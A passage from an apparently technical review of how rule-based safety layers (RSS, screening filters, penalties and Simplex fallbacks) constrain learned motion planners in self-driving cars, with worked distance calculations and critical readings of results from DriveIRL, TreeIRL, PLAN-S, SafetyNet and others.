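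In some crashes, nobody involved is clearly responsible. Suppose our car follows at 56.5 m, and the car ahead swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. Our car now has 56.5 m in which to stop. In the worst case, braking at 4 m/s², it would hit the stationary vehicle at about 14 m/s, while at 8 m/s² it would stop in time. Under RSS, our car could assume that the driver ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front. That driver was not doing so, but was not involved in the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that blame is unclear here, and point out that the crash could not have happened if everybody had followed the rules. Human drivers do not always follow them, so this offers little protection on a shared road.

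### Machine-checked proofs and further rules

Mobileye wrote its proofs by hand. Hasuo warned that people easily make mistakes in such proofs when the traffic situation is complicated, and suggested using theorem provers, programs that check every step. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used one called KeYmaera X, which is made for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

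Their model lets the controller choose any acceleration within the car's limits while the distance is safe, and requires the proper response otherwise. They proved that a controller that follows this scheme cannot cause a collision between two cars in one lane, whether they drive in the same direction or towards each other. The main step was finding a property that remains true throughout the drive. For same-direction traffic, if the rear car braked at b_min and the front car at b_max, the rear car would never stop beyond the front car's stopping point.

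They also proved that the distances are minimal. If the cars start even slightly closer than d_min, some permitted behaviour leads to a crash. The 56.5 m in the example therefore includes no extra margin, and a shorter distance would be safe only under different assumptions.

Strauss and Mitsch's proofs don't cover lateral movement, which they left to future work. A car has to stop before it can reverse, but it can move left and then right without stopping, so the longitudinal argument doesn't apply directly. Their motion model also leaves out tyre friction.

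They then translated controllers from the model into Python and proved that the translated program can't reach any state that the model rules out, provided that the computer's arithmetic is exact. Testing the code was useful where they had no proof. In one simulation they gave the rear car a deliberately faulty controller, which kept accelerating for one time step after it should have begun to brake. A monitor derived from the model raised an alarm at that step. The car later crashed, although a proper response at the time of the alarm would have prevented the crash. A crash without a prior alarm would have pointed to an error in the model. Simulation also let them see how particular parameter values affect a drive, which a proof for all values does not show.

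Hasuo contributes a general form for RSS rules that makes new ones easier to add. Each rule pairs a condition C, which the software can check from current measurements, with a proper response P. For the rule to be valid, carrying out P from any state where C is true must not lead to a collision, and the car must behave responsibly throughout. The proof that P avoids a collision may assume that other drivers behave responsibly, and the proof that our car behaves responsibly gives those drivers grounds to rely on it. In the car-following rule, C is a gap longer than d_min, and P is to brake at b_min after the response time.

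Hasuo proves that, with rules in this form, a drive is free of collisions if at every moment either some condition C is true or the car is carrying out a response P that it began while the matching C was true. Having a rule for every moment is difficult because someone has to derive and prove a separate rule for each of the many kinds of traffic situation. Where no rule applies, a simplex architecture leaves the complex controller in charge of the car, so a learned planner may have the least supervision in the most unusual situations.

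Later work extends RSS. One version that Hasuo cites allows swerving as well as braking in the proper response, which permits shorter gaps. Wang's review mentions a goal-aware version, which uses program logic (formal rules for reasoning about what a program will do) to handle more complex plans. It also mentions a probabilistic version that allows for measurement errors and adjusts the safe distance to a chosen level of risk.

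### A learned policy under RSS at intersections

Wang, Fernandez and Stiller at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) have combined RSS with a policy learned from human drivers. Their paper, *Learning Safe and Human-like High-level Decisions for Unsignalized Intersections*, covers junctions without traffic lights, where a car has to give way to others that it sometimes cannot see.

The rule layer lets the car go only if it can get through safely, and otherwise makes sure it can still stop before the paths cross. Getting through counts as safe if the vehicle with priority would have to brake only gently, or if the car would be clear at least half a second before that vehicle could arrive. The half-second margin comes from recorded crossings by human drivers. When the car merges into a lane, the vehicle behind must be able to keep its RSS distance with gentle braking. Where a building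 or parked car blocks the view, the check assumes that a vehicle is just out of sight.

The one exception is when the view is so poor that the car could otherwise never go. It may then creep forward at about 1 m/s, even into the path of other traffic. Wang and colleagues consider this compatible with RSS, but it meets neither of their own conditions, so the safety argument is weaker in this case.

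The learned part decides whether the car approaches the junction by braking steadily, braking early, or keeping its speed up and braking late if it has to. The software simulates 500 possible futures for each option, which takes 80 ms for all three on a laptop. It then computes a weighted sum of eight features that describe progress, comfort, risk and the effect on other road users. One feature is how often the car would brake hard because it was about to lose its RSS-safe options, so the learned score takes this braking into account before it happens. According to Wang and colleagues, human drivers prefer one harsh stop in 100 uncertain crossings to 100 gentle stops of which 99 were unnecessary.

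The weights come from 20,240 moments in recordings of four intersections and three roundabouts. Wang and colleagues conclude from the weights that drivers care most about progress and risk. Comfort has a weight of only 0.5, compared with −3.2 for the risk of an emergency. In the same recordings, drivers violated RSS by the way they took the right of way in 17.1% of 11,081 crossings.

The simulation experiment compared the learned policy with a cautious one that always braked steadily and a fast one that always braked late. The table shows how often each policy had to brake hard and its mean distance from the recorded human driver's path over time.

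| Test | Hard braking: cautious | Fast | Learned | Distance from human: cautious | Fast | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections, clear view | 5.0% | 17.1% | 9.7% | 8.46 m | 10.51 m | 9.94 m |
| Intersection, poor view | 2.5% | 30.3% | 7.3% | 9.98 m | 9.38 m | 9.51 m |
| Three roundabouts | 0.8% | 24.2% | 4.0% | 6.40 m | 6.31 m | 6.36 m |
| Roundabout not used in training | 0.4% | 13.4% | 0.9% | 6.58 m | 6.13 m | 6.02 m |

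The learned policy is a good compromise between the fast and cautious policies. It achieved 50% to 82% of the fast policy's increase in average speed over the cautious one, with far less hard braking than the fast policy. Giving it advance knowledge of where other vehicles were going changed the results only slightly.

The evidence that the learned policy drives more like a person is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The cautious policy was closest to the human drivers when the view was clear, and the fast policy was closest when the view was poor. The learned policy was closest only at the roundabout it had not seen in training, and at the other three roundabouts the policies were within 9 cm of each other.

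These results count against a strong version of the relocation claim. All the policies were subject to the same RSS rules, yet at the intersection with a poor view the rate of hard braking ranged from 2.5% to 30.3%, depending on how the car approached, so the rules evidently left a lot to the learned policy. The experiment provides much less evidence about containment, because Wang and colleagues did not run the learned policy without RSS or train one on bad drivers. Most of the other vehicles followed their recorded paths until they came too close to another car or made an unsafe crossing, so the simulation shows only part of how drivers would react. Wang's thesis reports that the key part of the approach has since run on experimental vehicles, on a test track and on public roads.

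## Screening candidate trajectories before the learned cost chooses

In a screening planner, the rule layer first removes forbidden trajectories, and the learned cost then ranks the rest. Phan-Minh and colleagues at the robotaxi company Motional designed DriveIRL this way and tested it in traffic on the Las Vegas Strip.

### How DriveIRL generates, checks and scores

DriveIRL usually generates 50 to 150 candidate trajectories per planning cycle. Each one holds a constant acceleration, between braking at 5 m/s² and speeding up at 1.5 m/s², and steers back to the lane centre if the car has drifted. Engineers wrote the trajectory generator by hand so that the car can physically follow every candidate. A safety filter then discards some candidates, and a small neural network with about 88,700 parameters scores the rest.

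The network uses six features: time to collision, the gap and relative speed to the vehicle ahead, the highest jerk, the highest lateral acceleration, speed compared with the limit, and how smoothly the candidate continues the motion of the past second. Phan-Minh and colleagues trained it with the maximum-entropy method on three fifths of a dataset of 182,032 clips, about 556 hours in all, of skilled human driving in Las Vegas. They left out lane changes because they mainly wanted to teach the car to follow other vehicles. The traffic was slow, with fewer than one clip in five going above 9.64 m/s, while the speed limit on the Strip was 15 m/s.

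The learned score is meant to handle the nuances, but it also provides much of the safety. Removing its time-to-collision feature raised collisions from 1 to 55 per 1,000 simulated scenarios, though this comparison appears to have been run without the filter.

### The filter at 20 m/s

The filter tests each candidate in one hypothetical scenario. The self-driving car follows the candidate for 1 s and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², with a jerk limit of 3.5 m/s³. All other vehicles brake at 3.5 m/s². The candidate passes if the distance to the vehicle ahead never falls below 1.5 m. Phan-Minh and colleagues describe this as a recursive guarantee, because the car should still have a safe way to stop after each second of driving.

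Leaving out the jerk limit, a candidate with acceleration a needs a gap of

v + a/2 + (v + a)²/5 − v_f²/7 + 1.5,

where v and v_f are the speeds of our car and the one ahead. The divisors 5 and 7 are twice the two braking rates. If both cars travel at 20 m/s and our car holds its speed, this gives 20 + 80 − 57.1 + 1.5 = 44.4 m. The table adds other candidates, and shows what the filter would require if its designers had assumed that the front car could brake at 8 m/s², as in the RSS example.

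| Acceleration in the first second | Gap needed, front car brakes at 3.5 m/s² | Gap needed, front car brakes at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| +1.5 m/s² | 57.6 m | 89.7 m |
| 0 | 44.4 m | 76.5 m |
| −1 m/s² | 36.1 m | 68.2 m |
| −2 m/s² | 28.2 m | 60.3 m |
| −3 m/s² | 20.7 m | 52.8 m |
| −5 m/s² | 6.9 m | 39.0 m |

A car that has learned to follow at 24 m therefore can't do so. At that gap the filter passes only candidates that brake harder than about 2.5 m/s², so the car drops back, and it can hold a steady speed only once the gap reaches 44.4 m (a headway of 2.2 s). The jerk limit accounts for about 7 m of that gap. The learned preference doesn't affect the final gap here, which at a given speed depends only on numbers that engineers chose: the 1 s before braking starts, the two braking rates, the jerk limit and the 1.5 m margin.

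This is essentially the RSS distance formula with different parameters, except that the filter uses the candidate's own acceleration where RSS assumes the worst case. The filter also doesn't depend on who is at fault. If another driver cuts in 24 m ahead, that driver has the duty to respond under RSS, but DriveIRL's filter makes our car brake.

The screening assumes that the front car brakes at 3.5 m/s², although cars can brake much harder. It also assumes gentle braking by our own car, which leaves some reserve. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² when the gap is 44.4 m, our car can still stop behind it by braking at just over 4 m/s² after one second. With a gap of 24 m, our car would need to brake at about 7 m/s², which is more than the 5 m/s² of the hardest-braking candidate.

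For two cars at equal speed, the formula never allows a steady headway below about 1.6 s, however slowly they drive. The human drivers had headways below 1.7 s in 6.2% of the clips, so the filter rules out some of their driving.

### What the filter changed in tests

Phan-Minh and colleagues replayed 3,000 test scenarios of 10 s each. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, so they did not react to the car. The table also includes the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard hand-written formula for following another car.

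| Measure | Learned score with filter | Learned score alone | Intelligent Driver Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Tailgating rate | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| Comfort (1 is best) | 0.815 | 0.830 | 0.898 |
| Progress (1 is best) | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.987 |
| Distance from the human's path | 2.20 m | 2.35 m | 4.48 m |

If the collision rates are shares of scenarios, they amount to about three collisions with the filter and nine without, too few for a reliable ratio. Comfort and progress were only slightly worse with the filter. The filter also brought the car slightly closer to the human's path, so its main effect in these scenarios can't have been to make the driving less human-like.

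The researchers measured tailgating against a fixed distance. If they had measured it relative to the human driver, a planner that copied a habitual tailgater would have scored perfectly. But the fixed distance is only 1.5 m, a headway of 0.075 s at 20 m/s, so a car following at 5 m, a quarter of a second behind, would not count as tailgating. The researchers also derived their thresholds from expert driving, adjusted them after experience on the road, and gave the human drivers a tailgating rate of exactly zero. The measure can therefore reveal driving that is worse than the experts' but can barely detect a headway habit that the planner shares with them. The filter uses the same 1.5 m, so it should do well on this measure.

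The first road trials were short. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route. The safety driver took over in zones where the test rules required it, such as construction sites, and twice because the car behaved badly. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the driver took over only where the rules required it. Even if the filter had made no difference, the chance of seeing no bad behaviour in 6.9 miles would have been about one in five.

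### Removing unsafe examples from the training data

The human's exact path is not among the generated candidates, so DriveIRL labels the closest candidate as the human's choice during training. The researchers remove candidates that might be unsafe before finding the closest one. In one experiment, they skipped this removal step and tested the resulting network on 1,000 scenarios.

| Training examples | Collision rate | Tailgating rate |
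|---|---|---|
| Possibly unsafe candidates removed | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| Possibly unsafe candidates left in | 0.036 | 0.049 |

This effect is much larger than the filter's effect at run time. A rule changed how the network learned to score trajectories, as well as limiting which ones it could select.

It is less clear why the examples were unsafe. Some may have been inaccurate copies of good driving. For example, coasting and then braking late can average out over a clip to gentle braking throughout, but a car that only brakes gently may hit the vehicle in front. Others may have been accurate copies of drivers who followed closely. In that case, engineers would have been removing an inherited habit at its source, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

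Running the badly trained network behind the filter would have directly tested containment, but Phan-Minh and colleagues don't report such a run.

### When the filter rejects every candidate

Suppose our car is travelling at 20 m/s and another car cuts in 24 m ahead at 15 m/s. The candidate that brakes hardest slows at 5 m/s² for one second, after which the filter's calculation uses a braking rate of only 2.5 m/s². On those assumptions our car needs 62.5 m to stop and the other car 32.1 m, so with the 1.5 m margin the gap would have to be at least 31.9 m. The gap is only 24 m, so every candidate fails.

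A crash can still be easy to avoid when the admissible set is empty. Here, braking at 5 m/s² throughout would stop our car in 40 m, about 16 m short of the other car even if that car brakes at 3.5 m/s². The filter rejects the plan because its check doesn't assume hard braking after the first second.

Phan-Minh and colleagues don't describe a fallback for when the filter rejects every candidate. In their trials a safety driver was ready to take over, and one published clip shows the driver doing so after the planner handled a sharp cut-in badly. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), also at Motional, acknowledge in *TreeIRL* that the filter may reject every candidate, but they don't say what the car then does.

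They are more concerned with a milder version of the problem. Most of DriveIRL's candidates brake or accelerate too much for the situation, so the few that pass the filter may all be unpleasant. In the example of a car 24 m behind another at the same speed, the learned score can only determine how hard the car brakes. Tomov and colleagues blame this lack of choice for the discomfort and slow driving they observed with the filter, and designed a different generator to fix it.

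### Generating better candidates with tree search

TreeIRL keeps DriveIRL's way of scoring but generates the candidates with Monte Carlo tree search, best known from programs that play Go, which builds a tree of possible futures. Every half second the car can take one of five values of jerk, from −2 to 2 m/s³, so an 8 s plan has about 150 billion possible sequences. The search explores only 400 branches, mostly those that have turned out well so far, and occasionally tries neglected ones. It estimates how a new branch will end by simulating the rest of the drive with the Intelligent Driver Model. This takes about 10 ms. The planner turns 100 of the most promising branches into candidates, and a network trained on 1,360 hours of expert driving picks the most human-like.

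TreeIRL has no hard collision check at this stage. A hand-written reward guides the search and penalizes a collision by 10 times the squared difference in speed. At a difference of 10 m/s the penalty is 1,000, while the penalty for half a second of braking at 7 m/s², the hardest allowed, is about 10, so the search will nearly always choose to brake. But the penalty for a contact at 0.5 m/s is only 2.5, so the search relies mainly on a separate penalty for gaps under 2 m to keep the car from creeping into the one ahead.

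The search also makes a more optimistic assumption about other drivers. DriveIRL's filter assumes they will all brake, whereas the search uses the single most likely prediction for each driver. It can therefore anticipate a cut-in, or keep going when a cut-in is unlikely, but it offers less protection when the prediction is wrong.

Tomov and colleagues first compared planners on nuPlan in 20-second simulations where the other vehicles again replayed their recorded movements. "DriveIRL-Safe" is DriveIRL with the filter.

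| Measure | DriveIRL | DriveIRL-Safe | Tree search alone | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All 7,051 scenarios** | | | | |
| Collisions | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Speed-limit violations (0 is best) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Shortest projected time to collision | 3.85 s | 3.97 s | 3.68 s | 3.90 s |
| Progress compared with the human | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Comfort | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
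| Distance from the human's path | 3.53 m | 3.56 m | 3.82 m | 3.75 m |
| **134 difficult cut-ins** | | | | |
| Collisions | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Comfort | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Distance from the human's path | 5.50 m | 3.30 m | 6.60 m | 5.28 m |

On the full set, the collision rates are too similar to distinguish the planners. But on the difficult cut-ins, the filter halved DriveIRL's collisions and brought the car much closer to the human's path, presumably because the human drivers braked and the unfiltered planner often didn't brake enough. However, the filter made the ride less comfortable.

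The filtered planner still collided in about one cut-in out of six, and the benchmark counts only collisions that the car could have avoided by slowing down, so containment did not hold in these tests. One reason may be the cut-in case described above, in which the filter has no candidates left to choose from, but Tomov and colleagues do not investigate this.

### Road tests of the filter and the learned score

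Tomov and colleagues then tested all four planners on public roads in Las Vegas. The table gives miles of automated driving per event, so higher is better.

| Event | DriveIRL | DriveIRL-Safe | Tree search alone | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance driven | 64.3 | 87.9 | 115.8 | 268.4 |
| Any safety takeover | 1.4 | 6.8 | 7.7 | 17.9 |
| Takeover to avoid hitting the car ahead | 2.6 | 87.9 | 57.9 | none |
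| Takeover after a cut-in | 5.4 | 44.0 | none | none |
| Takeover at a traffic light | 8.0 | 12.6 | 19.3 | 67.1 |
| Driving too slowly | 5.9 | 2.8 | none | 134.2 |
| Any discomfort | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

Comparing DriveIRL with DriveIRL-Safe isolates the filter's effect. When the rates are converted back into counts, takeovers to avoid hitting the car ahead fell from 25 in 64 miles to 1 in 88 miles with the filter, and takeovers after cut-ins fell from 12 to 2. Takeovers at traffic lights fell only from 8 to 7. The filter that Phan-Minh and colleagues describe checks the distance to the vehicle ahead and has no rule about lights. This is fairly direct evidence for relocation, because the rule layer made a large difference in the situations it covered and far less elsewhere. The filter also made complaints about slow driving more frequent, from one every 5.9 miles to one every 2.8.

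Tree search alone and TreeIRL use the same generator, so comparing them shows the effect of the learned score. Adding the score more than doubled the distance between takeovers and reduced jerky driving from one instance every 2.8 miles to one every 13.4. The score was meant to improve comfort, and it apparently also improved safety.

Measured by all safety takeovers, TreeIRL was about 12 times safer on the road than DriveIRL. Tomov and colleagues report a difference of about two orders of magnitude, which is true of takeovers to avoid hitting the car ahead. TreeIRL had 15 safety takeovers, of which 4 were at traffic lights and 11 fit none of the table's categories. The safety drivers decided for themselves when to intervene, and later simulations showed that a substantial number of cases would not have ended in a crash without the intervention.

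The planners also differed in the software that turns the chosen trajectory into one the car can follow. The two DriveIRL versions used Lab2Car and the two tree-search planners used a simpler smoother, because each planner had worked better with the one it was given in earlier tests. Differences in results between the two families may therefore come partly from this software, which was the same within each family.

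Lab2Car may also weaken the filter. It converts the chosen trajectory into limits on where the car may be at each moment, then computes a new trajectory within them. The car therefore follows a slightly different trajectory from the one the filter checked. Lab2Car can take other vehicles into account, but Tomov and colleagues did not use that option. In 717 detailed simulations of the whole vehicle, the version with the filter came within 1.5 m of the car ahead more often than the version without it (0.24 against 0.20), although the filter is meant to prevent this. The change of trajectory could be one reason, and the researchers don't give another.

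Motional has changed its plans since DriveIRL. Hu (2025), an engineer at the company, wrote in *Technical Speaking* in February that it was replacing rule-based planning with an end-to-end learned system. TreeIRL still centres on a hand-written reward, so it isn't clear how much of TreeIRL Motional will keep.

### Hard screening compared with weighted penalties

Engineers can also leave every candidate in the running and subtract points from the dangerous ones. Qiu, He and colleagues (2026) do this in *PLAN-S*. They start from WoTE, an existing learned planner that scores 256 fixed trajectories, and leave its main network unchanged. They add a map of the surroundings with four layers: moving obstacles, stationary obstacles, areas off the road, and preferred lanes. The cost c of a trajectory is its average over the map, where obstacles and off-road areas count against it and preferred lanes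 count in its favour. The new score is

r_new = r + λ log(1 − σ(c)),

where r is the original learned score, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and σ squeezes c into the range from 0 to 1. The penalty is close to zero for a trajectory with a very low cost. For a high cost it is roughly −λc, so it keeps growing but remains finite.

Suppose λ = 1. Trajectory A has a learned score of 5 and passes close to a parked truck, so its cost is 3. Trajectory B has a learned score of 1 and keeps clear of everything, so its cost is −3. After the penalty, A scores 5 − 3.05 = 1.95 and B scores 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so the planner still picks A. A hard rule that excluded A would leave B, whatever the learned scores were.

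Penalties also affect trajectories that no rule forbids. A penalty can reverse the order of two safe trajectories if one passes slightly closer to a kerb, whereas screening keeps the remaining trajectories in the order the learned score gave them. However, penalties never leave the planner without a candidate, because it can still choose the least bad trajectory when all of them are bad.

Qiu and colleagues tested a hand-designed and a learned version of the map on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from nuPlan recordings. Higher scores are better.

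| Measure | WoTE | With hand-designed penalty | With learned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 98.5 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| Time to collision | 94.9 | 97.7 | 97.5 |
| Staying on the road | 96.8 | 96.8 | 96.5 |
| Progress | 81.9 | 81.7 | 81.6 |
| Comfort | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Overall | 88.3 | 89.4 | 89.1 |

The hand-designed penalty gave the car more room in close situations and barely reduced comfort or progress, but the collision score didn't change. DriveIRL's filter seems to have reduced collisions but made the ride less comfortable. These results would make sense if a penalty mostly affects the choice between trajectories with similar scores and a strong learned preference can still override it. But the comparison is indirect, because the two projects used different planners and tests, and Qiu and colleagues did not try a hard filter.

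Adding the hand-designed and learned costs gave an overall score of 88.9, lower than either achieved alone. Qiu and colleagues think that the two costs encode different preferences and that their sum disturbs the ranking of trajectories. The differences in score are small, and the paper leaves repeated training runs to future work, so they could be partly due to chance.

In the 990 scenes where WoTE had scored worst, the learned penalty averaged 56.5, compared with 39.3 for the hand-designed one. It scored about two points lower on the remaining scenes. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a learned cost can account for context that a fixed rule misses. This may be right, but they selected the hard scenes by WoTE's failures. Any change that makes the planner depart more from WoTE's choices will tend to help where WoTE failed and hurt where it succeeded.

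Driving style also changes the learned penalty itself. In one example, an "aggressive" setting shrinks the high-cost areas around other vehicles and a "conservative" setting enlarges them, so the software has no boundary that stays fixed across styles. DriveIRL's filter uses the same 1.5 m distance and assumed braking rates for every style.

Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan (2025) go further in *FLoRA* and learn the scoring rules from demonstrations. The rules are logical formulas that people can read, such as one requiring a car with a safe time to collision to also meet all the comfort limits. *FLoRA* argues that such rules are hard to write by hand, because many have exceptions (a driver may briefly exceed the speed limit to overtake) and because nobody knows exactly where to set the thresholds. In the paper's nuPlan simulations, the learned rules did better than rules written by experts.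 But nuPlan's demonstrations contain almost only correct driving, so such a method has few examples of what the rules should forbid.

### Aurora's proposer-ranker

Aurora describes a similar architecture for its trucks and calls it a proposer-ranker. According to Bagnell, the software proposes a broad set of behaviours, ranks them and starts to follow the best. It applies simple requirements at the proposal stage, where it considers only trajectories that a truck can drive. It applies more complicated ones during ranking, such as the requirement that the truck must not avoid one collision by causing another.

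The ranking also contains the "invariants", such as staying on the roadway. Bagnell points out that engineers can write this rule only if the software explicitly represents the roadway. A reward learned from expert drivers with the maximum-entropy method determines the rest of the ranking. Where demonstrations are missing or uninformative, Aurora's staff label simulated situations, which gives the ranking some guidance about events that few drivers have encountered.

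Urmson (2024) argues in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* that a system trained only to imitate human drivers will learn to roll through stop signs, as they commonly do. He expects developers of purely learned systems to end up patching such habits one at a time, so Aurora prefers to encode clear traffic rules from the start.

Both articles are Aurora's own account and contain no performance figures. They also leave unclear whether a proposal that breaks an invariant is rejected outright or only ranked very low. Bagnell defines an invariant as a property that always holds, which suggests the proposal is rejected. According to a Business Wire press release, Aurora hired the firm Edge Case in early 2026 to audit its safety case, the documented argument that its trucks are safe to operate. In the release, Aurora's chief safety officer welcomed the result as confirmation of a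 strong foundation.

Urmson says Aurora's truck learns from experts how to make decisions that the traffic code doesn't specify, such as how quickly to slow down after being cut off. Motional's engineers used a distance rule for this case instead. On the road, the rule reduced takeovers per mile after cut-ins about eightfold, but made the car slower and less comfortable.

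## Replacing a learned plan that fails a check

Many neural planners output a single trajectory, so there are no other candidates to screen. Engineers can still add a simpler component that tests each plan against rules, with a rule-based plan replacing any that fails. The learned planner then has little influence on what the car does, because it has no cost function for ranking the alternatives.

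### The Simplex architecture

This pattern is the Simplex architecture, which Hasuo describes as a way to apply RSS. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha and presents it as a general way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

Sorting a list is a simple example. A fast, complicated program sorts the list, and a checker confirms that every item is present and in order. If the check fails, a slow program that engineers have proved correct sorts the original list instead. The final result is always correct, even when the fast program makes mistakes.

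Driving fits this scheme less well. Whether a trajectory is safe depends on what other road users do, which the checker can only predict. A fallback that brakes must also take over while there is still room to stop, whereas the slow sorting program can start at any time.

### How SafetyNet checks and replaces a plan

SafetyNet, which Vitelli and colleagues built at Toyota's Woven Planet, applies the pattern to city driving. Its learned planner receives the map, the route, the traffic lights, obstacles, and the positions and sizes of nearby road users. A neural network predicts how sharply the car should turn and how its acceleration should change at each time step. A simple motion model then converts these values into a trajectory, clipping any values the car couldn't reach.

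The researchers trained the network on 300 hours of driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco, mainly to match the human driver's positions. They also penalized jerk and sharp turning, and shifted the car's starting position in some examples to teach the planner to recover from small errors. The network imitates drivers directly, unlike inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a cost function from their driving.

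The finished trajectory has to pass three groups of checks:

- **Physical limits.** Jerk, acceleration, curvature and steering must stay within bounds that the researchers measured in vehicle tests. They usually set several of the bounds tighter for comfort.
- **Traffic law.** The trajectory fails if it runs a red light or a stop sign, violates another driver's right of way, or leaves the drivable surface.
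- **Collision risk.** The software looks for overlaps between the planned positions and the predicted positions of other road users. It also checks distance, time to collision and time headway.

The car follows a trajectory that passes everything. Otherwise, the fallback layer generates a set of lane-following substitutes, which hold a speed, hold a distance or make an emergency stop. It applies the same checks to each of them and selects

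τ = arg min ‖τ_learned − τᵢ‖, over all substitutes τᵢ that pass.

In words, it takes the permitted substitute closest to the rejected plan.

Suppose our car is following 30 m behind another at 20 m/s, and the learned planner proposes closing the gap to 24 m. Vitelli and colleagues don't publish their headway threshold, but if it were 1.5 s, the plan would fail. A substitute that holds 20 m/s would pass and would probably be the closest passing option to the learned plan. The learned planner would propose closing the gap again in the next cycle, and the layer would replace that plan too. The fallback could therefore stay in control for minutes because of a harmless difference in following distance.

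Choosing the substitute closest to the learned plan can preserve part of that plan's mistake. Suppose the learned planner has overlooked a stationary car 65 m ahead and plans to stay at 20 m/s. Our car could stop in about 60 m by braking immediately at 3.3 m/s², or by waiting one second and then braking at 5 m/s². Most passengers would prefer the early braking, but the formula selects the late braking because it is closer to the rejected plan. If the substitutes always included late braking, the layer could select it in every cycle until only the hardest permitted braking was left.

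### Results in simulation

Vitelli and colleagues tested the system on 80 hours of recordings, divided into 25-second scenes. The simulated car drove itself, while other road users kept to their recorded paths but could change speed to avoid a collision. This makes the test more realistic than a plain replay, but it may also hide some of the planner's mistakes. The table gives events per 1,000 miles.

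| Event | Learned planner alone | With fallback layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passiveness | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

A collision here means coming within 5 cm of a road user, an obstacle or the edge of the road, so brushing a kerb counts. A close call means that, in a scene without a collision, the car comes within 25 cm of a road user, its time to collision falls below 1.5 s or its headway falls below 1 s. Some of the prevented collisions may therefore have become close calls. Collisions and close calls together fell by 70%.

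The remaining collision rate is uncertain because it probably rests on only a few collisions. If the recorded drives averaged 15 mph, 80 hours would cover 1,200 miles, and a rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles would mean five or six collisions. The drop from about 110 collisions is still far too large to be due to chance.

Braking counted as uncomfortable if jerk fell below −5 m/s³. The layer checks jerk directly, so it should do well on this measure. The result suggests that substitute plans usually didn't jolt the passengers, but the measure would miss hard braking that built up gradually.

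The safety layer made the car more passive, meaning that it more often drove over 5 m/s slower than the human had in the recording and was behind the human's position. Vitelli and colleagues consider this increase necessary to reduce collisions. The learned planner was already passive without the layer, and more training data stopped helping. They attribute this to causal confusion, in which a network learns a coincidence instead of a cause. For example, it could learn that a stationary car should stay put, because stationary cars in recordings usually remain stationary from one moment to the next.

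The researchers also trained planners on 5, 50 and 150 hours of data. Without the layer, those trained on less than 50 hours were unstable. They collided far more often, left the route or never moved at all. With the layer, collisions were close to zero for every amount of training data. This is good evidence for a weak form of containment, in which the rules prevent most collisions even when the learned planner is poor. The strict form, in which the rules prevent every collision, fails because some collisions remained. An undertrained planner also differs from one that has accurately learned bad driving, because the second might pass the checks more often.

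Most of the faults the researchers traced by hand had little to do with human habits. The network cut corners, which human drivers do too, but it also treated buses as if they were the size of cars. Near traffic lights, it sometimes failed to yield to oncoming vehicles because of the artificial shifts in its training examples. SafetyNet's results therefore show how well rules can correct errors in imitating human drivers, but they provide much less evidence about how well rules can correct bad habits that a network has copied accurately.

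The layer missed some failures because it set no minimum distance to the lane boundary and didn't fully allow for errors in predicting other drivers. In one simulation, a plan that had passed every check brought the car close to the dividing line just as an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. By then, no substitute plan could restore a comfortable distance. In *Safe Real-World Autonomous Driving by Learning to Predict and Plan*, Pini, Perone and colleagues later proposed modelling several possible futures for both the car and the road users around it.

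### Trials in San Francisco

Vitelli and colleagues then drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The car merged, yielded to pedestrians and steered around parked cars. The fallback layer controlled the car for about 7.9% of the driving time.

The paper concludes that the learned planner drives safely more than 90% of the time. This assumes that every plan that passed the check was safe, but in simulation a plan had passed and still led to trouble. Some plans that failed may also have been harmless, since breaking a comfort limit can trigger a replacement. The trial was too short to provide much evidence about collisions. At the simulated rate of one every 217 miles, a car would have an even chance of completing 150 miles without one. The paper reports no road test with the safety layer switched off.

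Niendorf and Agon (2021) report in *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* that the learned planner was the default on the company's test cars in San Francisco and Palo Alto by November 2021. They describe the rule layer as a way to guarantee certain behaviours while the planner improves. For instance, if the learned plan would stop the car too close to a red light, the layer enforces a minimum distance.

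Early versions of the planner crossed the inner lane boundary on turns and left the road. The engineers added more turns to the training data instead of leaving this fault to the rules. A good rule layer can hide such faults, which is one reason to test the planner without it. Niendorf and Agon say their simulator allows such tests.

### Production arrangements in 2026

The Mercedes-Benz CLA, with NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software, comes closest to the Simplex pattern. In a keynote transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, chief executive Jensen Huang said that the car runs two complete driving systems, or stacks, in parallel. One is a learned stack that turns camera images directly into driving commands. A "policy and safety evaluator" lets it drive when confidence is high and otherwise switches to a classical stack. NVIDIA spent six or seven years building the classical stack so that engineers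 could trace its decisions.

Huang called the learned stack Alpamayo, but NVIDIA's announcement describes the Alpamayo models as large "teachers" that don't run directly in the vehicle and from which developers derive smaller models. A diagram from NVIDIA (2025) shows safety guardrails and a test for anomalies and uncertainty, followed by either a validated learned plan or a fallback plan, so low confidence may be only one of the triggers for the fallback. NVIDIA gives no thresholds in the keynote or the diagram.

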